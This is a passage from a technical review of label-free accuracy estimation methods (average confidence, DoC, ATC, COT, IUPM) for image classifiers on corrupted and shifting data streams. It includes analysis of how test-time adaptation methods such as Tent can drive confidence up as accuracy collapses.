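| Press and colleagues, ImageNet-C | 10.06 | – | 6.61 | 7.44 | 2.23 |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | – | 6.57 | 6.44 | 2.28 | 3.18 |
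| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-100-C | – | 9.46 | 7.80 | 3.85 | 2.41 |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10-C | 32.6 | 6.5 | 11.7 | 4.1 | – |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-100-C | 46.7 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 4.2 | – |

Much of the disagreement about DoC comes from how overconfident the networks were on clean images. DoC can lower AC's error by at most the clean gap, which was about 3.6 points for the ResNet-50. Li and colleagues' figures imply gaps of at least 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 38 on CIFAR-100, so DoC looks much better than AC there. Liu and colleagues had already applied temperature scaling to the outputs used by every method except ALSA. This left almost no gap for DoC to remove on CIFAR-10, so it barely improved on AC.

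Almost any correction also looks good against a baseline of raw AC, but temperature-scaled AC is much harder to beat. Li and colleagues got their best results from an ensemble that averages three corrected scores, with errors of 2.8 points on CIFAR-10, 2.5 on CIFAR-100 and 3.9 on skin-lesion photographs from seven other collections. They used different combinations for different tasks and metrics, so these results don't come from one fixed method. They also did not test COT, which had the lowest error in two of the other three rows.

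Class balance also matters, because class-specific corrections have far more error to correct when class sizes are very uneven. Both newer studies trained their CIFAR networks on uneven numbers of images per class, but the ratio between the most common and rarest class was 3 to 1 for Liu and colleagues and 100 to 1 for Li and colleagues.

How accurate a method appears can depend on the measure, even for similar networks. Deng and colleagues reported an $R^2$ of 0.984 for COT with a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, while Press and colleagues found an average error of 22 points with a transformer of the same size. Both results can be true because $R^2$ can be high despite a large constant error.

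These results favour ATC or COT over AC and DoC for corrupted images, and COT did better than ATC on two of the three benchmarks where both were tested. They do not show that any method is safe to use on an unfamiliar network. Li and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample when the shift may be severe, and treating strong disagreement between confidence scores as a warning sign.

### Small and class-ordered batches

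COT compares the predicted classes with a known class mix, but a small batch rarely has that mix. Consider a network that gets every image right with full confidence. Its predicted proportions equal the true proportions in the batch, which differ by chance from those in the data as a whole. COT has to relabel images until the two match, and counts each relabelled image as an error. For $K$ equally common classes and a batch of $n$ random images, where $n$ is much larger than $K$, the resulting error is about

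$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2\pi n}}$$

Exact calculation gives the following average estimates for this perfect network:

| Images in the batch | COT's estimate, 10 classes | COT's estimate, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 85% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 87% |

With 64 images and 1,000 classes, at least 936 classes are missing from the batch, so COT has to give nearly every image a wrong label. A batch of 2,000 may be enough for ten classes but not for ImageNet. The full ImageNet-C test sets avoid this problem because, unlike a real stream, they contain exactly 50 images of each class.

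When Press and colleagues gave COT only 1,000 test images and 1,000 clean ones, its error on ImageNet-C rose from 2.23 to 36.67 points, and its average error over the 23 datasets rose from 8.17 to 23.87. Its error on the obfuscated images stayed close to zero, since overestimating the number of wrong predictions does no harm when nearly all of them are wrong.

SoftmaxCorr has a similar problem if the reference proportions are even. The same perfect network would score about

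$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(K-1)/n}}$$

which is 0.94 for 64 images and ten classes, 0.71 for 1,000 images and 1,000 classes, and only 0.25 for 64 images and 1,000 classes. Estimating the proportions from the batch itself, as Tu and colleagues do with a vision-language model, can avoid this penalty. It works only if that model still recognises the corrupted images.

Batches sorted by class cause larger errors. Suppose a camera records 64 frogs in a row and a ten-class network classifies them all correctly with full confidence. COT assumes equal numbers of each class, so it estimates an accuracy of 10%. The scaled nuclear norm is 0.32, the same as if the network had labelled every image in a balanced batch as a frog, because the outputs are identical in the two cases.

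Deng and colleagues removed images from ImageNet-C to test the effect of uneven class sizes. COT, the nuclear norm and SoftmaxCorr tracked accuracy when the rarest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the most common class, but became less reliable below that ratio. AC and DoC tracked accuracy at every level of imbalance, down to a ratio of 0.1.

A practitioner can pool batches until their class mix is close to that of the clean data. Collecting 2,000 images takes about 31 batches of 64, and if the corruption grows meanwhile, the estimate averages over milder and stronger corruption. If the images arrive ordered by class, even 2,000 may cover only a few classes. AC, DoC and ATC work on any batch size and don't require a particular class mix, but they cannot detect when predictions collapse onto a few classes.

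## Streams of growing corruption with a fixed model

A fixed model's output for an image does not depend on the images that came before it. Its average confidence (AC) can still move further from its accuracy over a stream, but only because the images get worse. The added gap disappears when clean images return.

### No memory from batch to batch

A batch's confidence gap depends only on the images in that batch, so reordering the batches only reorders the gaps. In the earlier two-class example, if the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 to 2 to 3 and then falls back to 2 and 1, the expected gaps are 0, 19, 28, 19 and 0 points.

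Earlier batches don't affect difference of confidences (DoC) or average thresholded confidence (ATC) either, because the owner sets DoC's offset and ATC's threshold on clean images and then leaves them fixed. Confidence optimal transport (COT) compares the images within a batch, but earlier batches affect it only if the owner pools them.

Measurements on separate test sets therefore also apply to streams. Ovadia and colleagues found higher calibration errors at higher severities without running a stream, and their networks would have shown the same errors if they were given those test sets one after another.

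Errors in the count of correct predictions add up across batches, even when AC is no further off on the last batch than on the first. If AC is 10 points too high on each of 100 batches of 64 images, the owner overcounts the correct predictions by 640.

Many networks rescale their internal signals with a mean and variance. A fixed model uses the values stored during training, but some software recalculates them from each test batch. An image's output then depends on the other images in its batch, though not on earlier batches. *RDumb* treats this recalculation as a form of adaptation.

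Zang and colleagues prefer to leave a radar detector fixed until its estimated performance has dropped substantially. Unnecessary updates cost money, and a detector that trains on its own wrong predictions can accumulate errors.

### Delay from running averages

Single batches are noisy, so a model's owner may plot an average over recent batches. This average depends on earlier batches, even though the fixed model's predictions do not. Suppose the average covers 20 batches, and the confidence gap starts at 1 point and rises by 1 point per batch. In batch 20 the gap is 20 points, but the average is 10.5. If clean images with no gap then return, the average is still 7.75 points after ten clean batches and reaches zero only after 20.

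A researcher who has labels and averages the gap in this way understates the current error. An owner without labels who averages AC over the same batches overestimates current accuracy. Suppose accuracy and AC are both 90% before the first batch, and accuracy then falls by 2 points per batch while AC falls by 1. In batch 20, accuracy is 50% and AC is 70%. The 20-batch average of AC is 79.5%, which is 29.5 points above the current accuracy. Overconfidence accounts for 20 of those points, and including earlier batches, when AC was higher, accounts for the other 9.5.

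Another common average uses exponential fading, which multiplies the old average by a factor $\alpha$ and adds $1-\alpha$ times the newest value. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) shows that under steady drift a faded average lags by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ batches. A plain average over $W$ batches lags by $(W-1)/2$. With $\alpha$ at about 0.905, fading smooths independent noise as well as a 20-batch window does and has the same 9.5-batch lag. After a sudden change, however, the window contains no old batches once 20 new ones have arrived, while the faded average still gives the old ones a weight of 13.5%.

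A shorter window reduces lag but leaves more random error in the average. Suppose an owner measures accuracy on 64 labelled images per batch, with a random error of about 6 points, while the true accuracy falls by 1 point per batch. A window of four or five batches gives the smallest root-mean-square error, about 3.35 points, compared with 9.6 points for a window of 20 batches.

Correlated inputs make averaging less effective. Prati and de Faria ran a fixed classifier on a stream of electricity-market records, and the variance of its faded error rate was nine times what independent errors would have produced. The average was only as precise as one over about 11 independent records, rather than the expected 99, although some of the extra variation may have been real drift. On airline data, correlation raised the variance by only about 4%.

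Late labels cause a further delay. Until a label arrives, Prati and de Faria score the prediction with the model's calibrated class probabilities. If every label arrives after its prediction has left the window, the accuracy estimate is the average of the calibrated confidences. The calibration is out of date too, because it relies on labels that have already arrived.

### Tracing labels back through the stream

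*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence-based estimates with its own method, IUPM, on fixed models whose inputs change gradually. IUPM starts from a labelled batch and carries its labels forward through the stream.

IUPM links each new batch to the one before it. It takes the network's internal features for both batches and uses optimal transport to find the pairing with the smallest total squared distance. An image can divide its weight among several images in the previous batch. Multiplying the weights back through all the batches gives $\Psi_t(j\mid i)$, the share of image $i$'s weight that ends up on labelled starting image $j$. If the network predicts class $\hat{y}_i$ for image $i$, and $y_j$ is the label of starting image $j$, the accuracy estimate is

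$$\hat{A}_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=\hat{y}_i}\Psi_t(j\mid i)$$

The inner sum is the estimated probability that the prediction is correct. AC has the same form but uses the softmax confidence instead of this sum.

Suppose an image has 0.7 of its weight on image A in the previous batch and 0.3 on image B. If A traces back entirely to cats, and B half to cats and half to dogs, its estimated probability of being a cat is 0.85. If the network labels the image "dog", IUPM estimates a 0.15 chance that this is correct, however confident the network is.

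In the first image test, Koebler and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They gradually rotated the digits by 180 degrees, changed their size or moved them across the image over 20 steps, using 200 different digits at each step. In the second, they ran a ResNet-50 on 500 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily classified ImageNet classes, and applied seven shifts that each grew over 20 steps. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. The direct match pairs every batch with the labelled starting images and skips the batches in between.

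| Estimate | Digits, turned | Digits, resized | Digits, moved | Photographs, seven shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 49.3 | 22.9 | 38.4 | 9.5 |
| DoC | 51.8 | 25.4 | 40.9 | 9.5 |
| ATC | 48.4 | 17.6 | 31.1 | 6.6 |
| Direct match | 21.9 | 6.8 | 31.1 | 13.5 |
| IUPM | 9.9 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 5.4 |
| IUPM with requested labels | 7.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 4.9 |

Like averages over severities, these means do not show that the errors grew. But Koebler and colleagues report that, for the rotated digits, every estimate except IUPM followed the true accuracy for only a few steps.

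DoC was about 2.5 points worse than AC on all three digit tests. This suggests that the network was about 2.5 points underconfident on the original digits and that AC was too high at nearly every later step. DoC's correction for the underconfidence would then have added about 2.5 points to an estimate that was already too high.

Rotating a digit can also make it look like another. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6, so a network that confidently classifies it as a 9 is wrong. Fog does not make one class look like another, so AC's 49-point error on rotated digits is a poor guide to its error in fog. The direct match is likely to pair the upside-down 6 with an upright 9, whereas IUPM can follow the 6 as it rotates.

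The photographs are closer to ordinary corruption, but four of the seven shifts were rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, which are not among the 15 standard corruption types. The other three were blur, contrast and brightness. None was noise, which has produced some of the largest confidence gaps elsewhere. On blur, contrast and brightness, the average error was 6.6 points for AC, 5.1 for ATC and 4.0 for IUPM. On rotation, however, IUPM's error was 10.2 points, against 5.6 for ATC. On blur, IUPM's error was 6.1 points, against 4.6 for a method that gives more weight to labelled images resembling the new ones.

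Using only ten classes makes the links easier to find. With 1,000 equally common classes and random batches of 500, about 61% of images would have no image of their own class in the previous batch, so IUPM would have to link them to images of other classes. Koebler and colleagues don't say whether the 500 photographs changed from step to step. If the same photographs were reused with slightly more corruption each time, linking them would be much easier than in a real stream.

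### How IUPM's errors accumulate

IUPM has a memory even when the model has none, so a wrong link at one step can pass a wrong label to every later step. Koebler and colleagues prove an upper bound on its error that grows with each step:

$$\left|\hat{A}_t-A_t\right|\le\sum_{i=1}^{t}L_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ limits how far the distribution of inputs moves at step $i$, and $L_i$ limits how quickly the class probabilities can change with that distance. If each step contributes 0.02, the bound is 2 percentage points after the first step and 40 after the twentieth. The actual error may be much smaller. Steps back towards clean images also add to the bound. If fog thickens and clears ten times, the bound keeps rising, even though AC's expected error returns to its clean level whenever the fog clears.

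The bound assumes that similar images in consecutive batches have similar class probabilities. If two images with different labels are a distance $d$ apart, $L_i$ must be at least $1/d$. Heavy corruption can leave cats and dogs with almost the same features, which makes $d$ tiny, $L_i$ large and the bound useless. Koebler and colleagues state that optimal transport gives the smallest estimation error of any way of linking consecutive batches, but they prove only that it gives the smallest bound.

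They also tested IUPM on simulated two-dimensional data, using three types of classifier and rotating the data by 2 degrees per step for 100 steps. On two interlocking crescents, IUPM's average error was 8 to 10 points, compared with 23 to 25 for the direct match and 32 to 37 for AC. The direct match followed one classifier's accuracy at first but failed once the decline sped up. On two round clusters, IUPM was still better than AC but was off by 29 to 30 points.

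To limit the accumulation, IUPM requests the true labels of half the images in a batch when the batch's uncertainty exceeds 0.1. It starts with the most uncertain images and carries their labels forward. The batch's uncertainty is the average of $\sqrt{q_i(1-q_i)}$, where $q_i$ is the estimated probability that prediction $i$ is correct. The threshold is strict, since the uncertainty would be 0.0995 even if every prediction had an estimated 99% chance of being correct.

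On the simulated points, requesting labels for the most uncertain half took 10 to 15 requests over 100 steps, compared with 22 to 35 when points were chosen at random. The requests reduced IUPM's error on rotated and shifted digits but made almost no difference on resized ones. Each request on the digits required labels for 100 of the 200 images in a batch. If those 100 were chosen at random, the model's owner could use them to estimate the batch's accuracy directly, with an average error of less than 3 percentage points.

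### Eight decades of yearbook portraits

Koebler and colleagues studied a natural shift using portraits from American high-school yearbooks. They trained a small convolutional network to classify portraits from 1930 to 1934 as male or female, used the 1935 portraits as the labelled starting point, and tracked the network on portraits from 1936 to 2013.

The network's accuracy stayed almost constant until 1966, then dropped sharply and partly recovered by 1996. The network was fixed, so changes in the portraits caused both the drop and the recovery. Koebler and colleagues suggest hairstyles as one cause, because many male students around 1980 wore their hair much as female students had around 1930. IUPM was the only method whose estimate fell with the accuracy. With requested labels, its estimate also followed the recovery.

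Koebler and colleagues then used the portraits' true labels to estimate the terms of the error bound. The estimated bound correlated with IUPM's actual error at 0.56, so it gave some indication of when the error was large. An owner without labels could not calculate the bound, because estimating $L_i$ requires finding similar images with different labels.

### Several corruptions on one image

The order of corruptions can matter when one image has several, as when fog lowers the contrast of a scene and the camera then adds noise. In the two-class example, suppose one corruption halves the feature and the other adds enough noise to double the feature's original standard deviation.

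| Corruption | Accuracy | AC | AC minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving alone | 0.841 | 0.735 | −0.106 |
| Noise alone | 0.691 | 0.885 | 0.194 |
| Halving, then noise | 0.609 | 0.864 | 0.255 |
| Noise, then halving | 0.691 | 0.796 | 0.105 |

Halving alone makes the classifier underconfident, yet halving before the noise produces the largest gap, because the noise is then stronger relative to the signal. Halving afterwards shrinks signal and noise together, which lowers confidence without changing any prediction. The gaps from halving alone and noise alone add up to 0.088, far below the gap for halving followed by noise. These calculations use an artificial classifier, so they show what can happen but not how large the effect is in real networks.

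The Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark (CCC) applies two corruptions to each image, so it can be used to study such combinations. It has 210 ordered pairs of corruption types and 21 severities for each corruption, or 92,610 combinations. *RDumb* measured how hard each combination is by running a fixed ResNet-50 on 5,000 images per combination, more than 463 million corrupted images in total.

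Each step on the path from one corruption to the next changes only one of the two severities. A path has 23 severity combinations on average for the 34% accuracy target, 34 for the 17% target and always 41 for the 2% target, with 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images at each combination. On the streams of 7.5 million images, the fixed ResNet-50 averaged 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5% accuracy.

Accuracy stays nearly constant along these paths, so any substantial change in AC would be a change in the confidence gap. The ResNet-50 must have produced a confidence for every image during the calibration runs, but *RDumb* reports only accuracy. Averaging those confidences for each of the 92,610 combinations would have given the gap.

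In the 2024 comparison by Press and colleagues, AC's error was about 5 points higher on CCC than on the single corruptions of ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C includes mild severities, while the three CCC targets average only about 18% accuracy, so the difference does not prove that combining corruptions makes AC worse. ATC and COT had slightly lower errors on CCC than on ImageNet-C. A fair comparison would match single and combined corruptions by how much they lower accuracy, as Su and colleagues did for corruption and unfamiliar subtypes.

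The CCC measurements also don't show how the error changes over time. Press and colleagues used only the first 25,000 images of each of the 27 streams, which cover between 5 and 25 combinations, and averaged the results. *AETTA* (2024) scores AC batch by batch on a stream of 15 corruption types, but for models that adapt.

In *No Frames, Just Frequencies*, Corti, Becker and Saukh (2026) applied up to four corruptions to each image, in the order brightness, blur, noise and a digital effect. They tested 63 mixtures on three small networks, with and without adaptation, and reported accuracy but not the error of any confidence-based estimate.

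Corti and colleagues designed their system for smart glasses. The glasses send a short summary of each frame's spatial frequencies to a paired device, such as a phone, which infers the mixture of corruptions and applies it to labelled clean images. The system then retrains part of the network on these images. An owner could also use them to measure a fixed model's accuracy under the inferred mixture, without relying on the model's confidence. The measurement would be accurate only if the device identified the mixture correctly and imitated it well.

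## Streams in which the model keeps adapting

An adapting model changes slightly with every unlabelled batch, so its output for an image depends on the images that came before. Adaptation often makes a model much more accurate on corrupted images. But with some methods, the model grows increasingly confident while its accuracy collapses. Average confidence (AC) then becomes a worse estimate of accuracy over the stream, even if the images get no harder. This has happened on some benchmarks but not others, and seems to depend on the method, its settings and the length of the stream.

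### How Tent adapts a network

Tent, the method on which many others build, works through the network's normalization layers. For a signal $h$ in one channel of the network, such a layer computes

$$h'=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned in training. Tent replaces the stored values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with values calculated from the current test batch. If fog raises every signal in a channel by the same amount, for example, subtracting the new mean removes the change.

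Tent then takes one gradient step on $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to lower the average entropy of the predictions on the batch:

$$L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{ik}\ln p_{ik}$$

Here $B$ is the number of images and $p_{ik}$ the probability of class $k$ for image $i$. Entropy is low when most of the probability falls on one class, so the step makes predictions more confident on the whole. The other weights, including those of the final layer, don't change. The recalculated mean and standard deviation apply to one batch only, but the new $\gamma$ and $\beta$ carry over to the next, so errors can accumulate only through $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

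Most of the gain in accuracy can come from recalculating the statistics alone. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested a large residual network on all 75 corrupted copies of the CIFAR-10 test set, going back to the original network for each copy. At severity 5, average accuracy was 56.5% for the fixed network, 79.6% with recalculated statistics and 81.4% with Tent.

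Recalculating the statistics can also reduce overconfidence. In the earlier two-class example, tripling the noise raises the standard deviation of the feature $x$ from $\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{10}$. Recalculation divides every $x$ by about 2.2 to restore the original spread. AC falls from 0.915 to about 0.83, while accuracy stays at 0.631. The gap narrows only from 28 points to 20 because correcting the confidence takes a temperature of 9, and the rescaling is equivalent to a temperature of 2.2.

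### Why lower entropy means higher confidence

With two classes, let $z$ be the difference between the two logits and $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability of the first class. The entropy is

$$H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which equals $-z$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p)$$

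A descent step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes $z$ to

$$z+\eta\,z\,p(1-p)$$

which is further from zero whether $z$ is positive or negative. The true label appears nowhere in the formula.

With $z=1$ and a learning rate of 1, the confidence is 0.731, and one step adds $1\times 0.731\times 0.269=0.197$ to $z$. The new $z$ of 1.197 gives a confidence of 0.768, and the entropy falls from 0.582 to 0.542. The step is the same if the prediction is wrong. Ten steps raise the confidence to 0.951. If 73.1% of the predictions were right at the original confidence, the same 73.1% are still right, but AC is now 22 points too high.

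The objective pushes confidence up most strongly when confidence is about 0.82, and the push fades as confidence approaches 1. The push never reverses, so the objective doesn't lower confidence that has become too high.

Tent cannot change $z$ directly for each image, because all images share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Suppose the two-class classifier has a single scale, so that $z=2\gamma x$. The derivative of the average entropy with respect to $\gamma$ is then

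$$-\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}z_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

When $\gamma$ is positive, this is negative unless every $z_i$ is zero, so each step increases $\gamma$. In the noisy example, doubling $\gamma$ would raise AC from 0.83 back to about 0.91 without changing any predictions. The entropy step would then undo nearly all the benefit of the new statistics.

A real network has many channels, and changing their scales by different amounts can also change its predictions. *RDumb* shows this with a model that has two features, one normalization layer and a linear classifier. The corruption slightly rotates two clouds of points and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. When this noise had a variance of 4, Tent raised the accuracy and it stayed high. With a variance of 25, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, because the updates passed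 through the best settings and continued towards others that made the model predict confidently from the noise.

### From clustering to drift

A similar rise and fall occurs in full-size networks. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for up to 50,000 steps on each of many corrupted ImageNet test sets and tracked the embeddings, the feature vectors the network computes for the images. To keep the analysis manageable, they limited it to 16 broad classes, which cover about a fifth of the images.

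They grouped the embeddings into 16 clusters and measured how well separated the clusters were. They also matched each cluster to a class and measured the cluster's distance from that class's average embedding on clean images. While accuracy was rising, the clusters became tighter and stayed close to the clean classes. Later the clusters drifted away from the clean classes and accuracy fell.

The clusters became better separated in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. Better separation correlated with larger gains in accuracy during the rise (0.70), and more drift correlated with larger losses during the fall (−0.79). A network can therefore sort images into increasingly distinct groups long after those groups have stopped matching the right classes. Press and colleagues defined the two phases by whether accuracy rose or fell, which requires labels. The number of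 steps before the turning point varied between test sets.

Over a stream, adaptation can reinforce its own errors, because each update changes the features of the next batch, and the predictions on that batch determine the next update. Suppose noise makes a network label too many images as frogs. An update that makes these predictions more certain changes scales and shifts that affect every image, so it may push more images in the next batch towards "frog". A network that labels everything "frog" with full certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. *AETTA* shows this kind of failure with Tent on CIFAR-100-C, where confidence rose as accuracy fell and the predictions became concentrated in a few classes.

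In the first phase, however, adaptation can improve a network using only images that it gets wrong, and the later damage comes from the drift. Press and colleagues took a set of images with moderate Gaussian noise, removed every image that the network had initially classified correctly, adapted the network to the rest, and tested it on other images with the same noise. Accuracy still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they left the correctly classified images in. Even after they removed all images whose true class was among the network's ten most probable, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

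*RDumb* also cautions against attributing collapse simply to growing logits. Logit growth is known to make entropy minimization fail on a toy dataset, but most test-time adaptation methods keep the final layer fixed. Logits can still grow if the features do, and *RDumb* found that the scales and shifts of a ResNet-50 grew throughout a long stream. However, this growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so it looks more like a consequence than a cause.

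### The same images with and without carried-over updates

*AETTA* provides the most direct test of how carried-over updates affect AC. It is mainly about a different accuracy estimator, but it includes AC as a baseline. The experiments used a ResNet-18, the 15 standard corruption types at severity 5 and batches of 64 images. The network either returned to its original parameters before each corruption type or adapted to all 15 in succession. The images were equally corrupted in both settings, so any difference in error must come from the updates.

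Each cell of the table gives AC's mean absolute error (MAE) in percentage points, first with the model starting fresh for each corruption and then with it adapting to the corruptions in succession.

| Method | How it differs from Tent | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | – | 6.26 → 41.10 | 17.34 → 58.29 | 20.67 → 19.34 |
| EATA | Skips uncertain and repetitive images, penalizes changes to the weights | 4.78 → 15.40 | 27.86 → 76.58 | 21.06 → 20.16 |
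| SAR | Skips uncertain images, favours updates that tolerate small changes in the weights | 5.21 → 5.21 | 24.56 → 24.05 | 24.42 → 21.91 |
| CoTTA | Averages predictions over altered copies of each image, restores some weights at random | 10.96 → 12.96 | 34.50 → 36.27 | 19.62 → 19.63 |
| RoTTA | Learns from a class-balanced memory of recent images | 6.01 → 12.57 | 24.18 → 27.19 | 21.03 → 17.56 |
| SoTTA | Learns from a class-balanced memory of confident images | 4.97 → 4.37 | 23.98 → 21.89 | 23.60 → 19.67 |

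The error in estimated accuracy grew by 35 points for Tent on CIFAR-10-C, and on CIFAR-100-C it grew by 41 points for Tent and 49 for EATA. It grew this much even though *AETTA* corrected for overconfidence by dividing all logits by a temperature of 2, the value that gave the best estimates on CIFAR-10-C. Without this correction, the confidences would have been higher still. With fresh starts, most methods had errors of 5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10-C. That is close to the best possible, because chance alone produces an average error of about 4 points in batches of 64 when accuracy is 80%.

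The results for Tent on CIFAR-100-C show how the error grew along the stream:

| Corruption, in order of arrival | Fresh start | In succession |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (1st) | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Shot noise (2nd) | 14.5 | 5.3 |
| Defocus blur (4th) | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| Motion blur (6th) | 19.9 | 50.4 |
| Snow (8th) | 17.3 | 70.8 |
| Brightness (11th) | 21.2 | 85.0 |
| JPEG compression (15th) | 15.9 | 89.6 |

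On shot noise, AC's error was about as large as chance would produce at an accuracy near 50%, so AC was nearly right. This is probably because the temperature of 2 made AC too low at first, and AC then rose past the true accuracy as Tent raised the confidences. A model owner who checked the estimate against labels at that point would have found it very accurate.

By the end, AC was certainly too high. *AETTA* also tests an accuracy estimate based on how often the network's predictions match those of a copy from just before the latest update. On the JPEG images, this agreement rate differed from the true accuracy by 97.3 points on average. Agreement cannot exceed 100%, so accuracy was at most 2.7%, while AC was around 90%.

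The adapted network's accuracy on clean images must also have been below 5%, because it differed from accuracy on the JPEG images by only 1.7 points on average. Unlike a fixed model, this network would not have recovered when clean images returned. An offset for difference of confidences (DoC) or a threshold for average thresholded confidence (ATC) set on the original network would also have been out of date.

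### Cases where the error did not grow

In most of the 18 combinations in the table, AC's error changed by less than 5 points, and it often fell. SAR's error stayed near 24 points on CIFAR-100-C, and its network was about 3 points more accurate when it kept its updates than when it was reset at each change of corruption. On ImageNet-C, none of the six methods had a noticeably larger error when the corruptions came in succession.

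The errors on ImageNet-C were steady, but they were about 20 points. *AETTA* gives only absolute errors, but their pattern suggests that AC was too low. With Tent and fresh starts, the error was 34.9 points on brightness, where accuracy was around 58%, and 9.5 points on contrast, where accuracy was around 15%. Overconfidence usually causes the opposite pattern, with the largest errors where accuracy is lowest. A temperature suited to ten classes may have lowered confidence too far for 1,000 classes.

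If so, the small improvement for Tent on ImageNet-C may hide a drift towards overconfidence. On brightness, AC's error was 28.7 points when the model adapted to the corruptions in succession, 6 fewer than when it started fresh. If AC was too low both times, confidence rose by 6 points relative to accuracy, as it would at the start of a collapse. This looks like progress in the MAE, which ignores whether AC is too high or too low.

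Results also differed between networks. SoTTA's error fell on ImageNet-C with the ResNet-18, but with a ResNet-50 it rose from 17.9 to 51.6 points, and accuracy in succession was at most 14%. Tent's error with the ResNet-50 was 23.58 points in both settings, possibly because its updates had almost no effect in this test. CoTTA, which works quite differently, had nearly the same errors, and the network's accuracy under Tent was at most about 31.6%, close to the 31.5% that *RDumb* reports for a ResNet-50 that only recalculates its statistics.

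Guha Majumdar and Saha looked for a collapse in accuracy on a stream of 256 batches but found none. The stream cycled through six CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severity 5, changing every 32 batches, and the network kept its updates throughout. Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice, with 160 other batches in between. From the first appearance to the second, Tent's accuracy rose from 74.4% to 76.4% on the noise and from 86.5% to 86.7% on the blur.

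Their experiment measured accuracy but not confidence, so AC could have drifted even though accuracy held up. The method that only recalculates statistics has no memory, and its accuracy was exactly the same on both occurrences. This suggests that the same images came back, in which case Tent may have gained from having already adapted to them. The stream was also short. In *AETTA*'s CIFAR-10-C stream, the 256th batch falls within the second corruption, where Tent's error had risen only from 8.4 to 12.8 points, compared with 68.0 on the fifteenth corruption.

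### Streams of millions of images

*RDumb* tested whether apparently stable methods remain stable on longer streams. It compared their accuracy on a 750,000-image stream of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with their accuracy on the 7.5-million-image streams of the Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark (CCC), whose difficulty stays nearly constant. The table gives average accuracy over the whole stream, in percent. ETA is EATA without its penalty on weight changes.

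| Method, ResNet-50 | 15 corruptions | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

ETA was the most accurate of these methods on the shorter stream and showed no sign of trouble, but it averaged 1.1% accuracy on the medium CCC streams, far below the fixed network. CoTTA, designed for continual adaptation, also did well on the shorter stream but fell below the fixed network on all three levels of CCC. Recalculating the statistics, which carries nothing over from batch to batch, beat the fixed network on every stream.

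EATA's penalty kept the ResNet-50 from collapsing but did not protect a vision transformer. With EATA, the transformer's accuracy was 38.5% on the medium streams and 8.6% on the hard ones, compared with 42.0% and 22.0% without adaptation. Strengthening the penalty lowered the medium-stream accuracy to 27.8% and then 16.5%.

These figures don't measure AC directly. A collapsed network that spread its probability evenly over 1,000 classes would have an AC near its accuracy. But Tent and ETA keep lowering entropy, which works against an even spread, and in *AETTA*'s CIFAR-100-C streams, confidence stayed high after accuracy had collapsed.

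### What may decide the outcome

The learning rate is one plausible cause of the differences. *AETTA* used the rates that each method's designers recommend. On the two CIFAR datasets, the rate was 0.001 for Tent and 0.005 for EATA, and both methods' errors grew. On ImageNet-C, both methods used 0.00025 and their errors were steady. SAR used 0.00025 on all three datasets, and its errors were steady on all of them.

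The learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. The ImageNet-C stream had five times as many updates, which should have made up for much of the difference in rate. SoTTA used a rate of 0.001 on all three datasets, and its error did not grow on CIFAR, perhaps because it learns only from confident images spread evenly over the classes.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. In *AETTA*, EATA's error on CIFAR-100-C averaged 37 points on the first corruption, before any change in the images. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran a version of EATA on CIFAR-10-C with a lower learning rate, a stricter filter for repetitive images and a penalty 2,000 times as heavy. Its accuracy was within 0.09 points, on average, of the accuracy with recalculated statistics, so EATA barely adapted beyond them. The two studies also used different networks, and neither isolated the effect of a single setting.

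More classes seem to increase the risk when other things are equal. *AETTA* used the same type of network and the same number of images for both CIFAR datasets, and the same learning rates for Tent and EATA. When the corruptions came in succession, Tent's error was 41 points with ten classes and 58 with 100, while EATA's rose from 15 to 77. The networks also made more mistakes from the start with 100 classes, which may be the real cause. Error did not grow with the ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, so the number of classes alone does not determine whether error grows.

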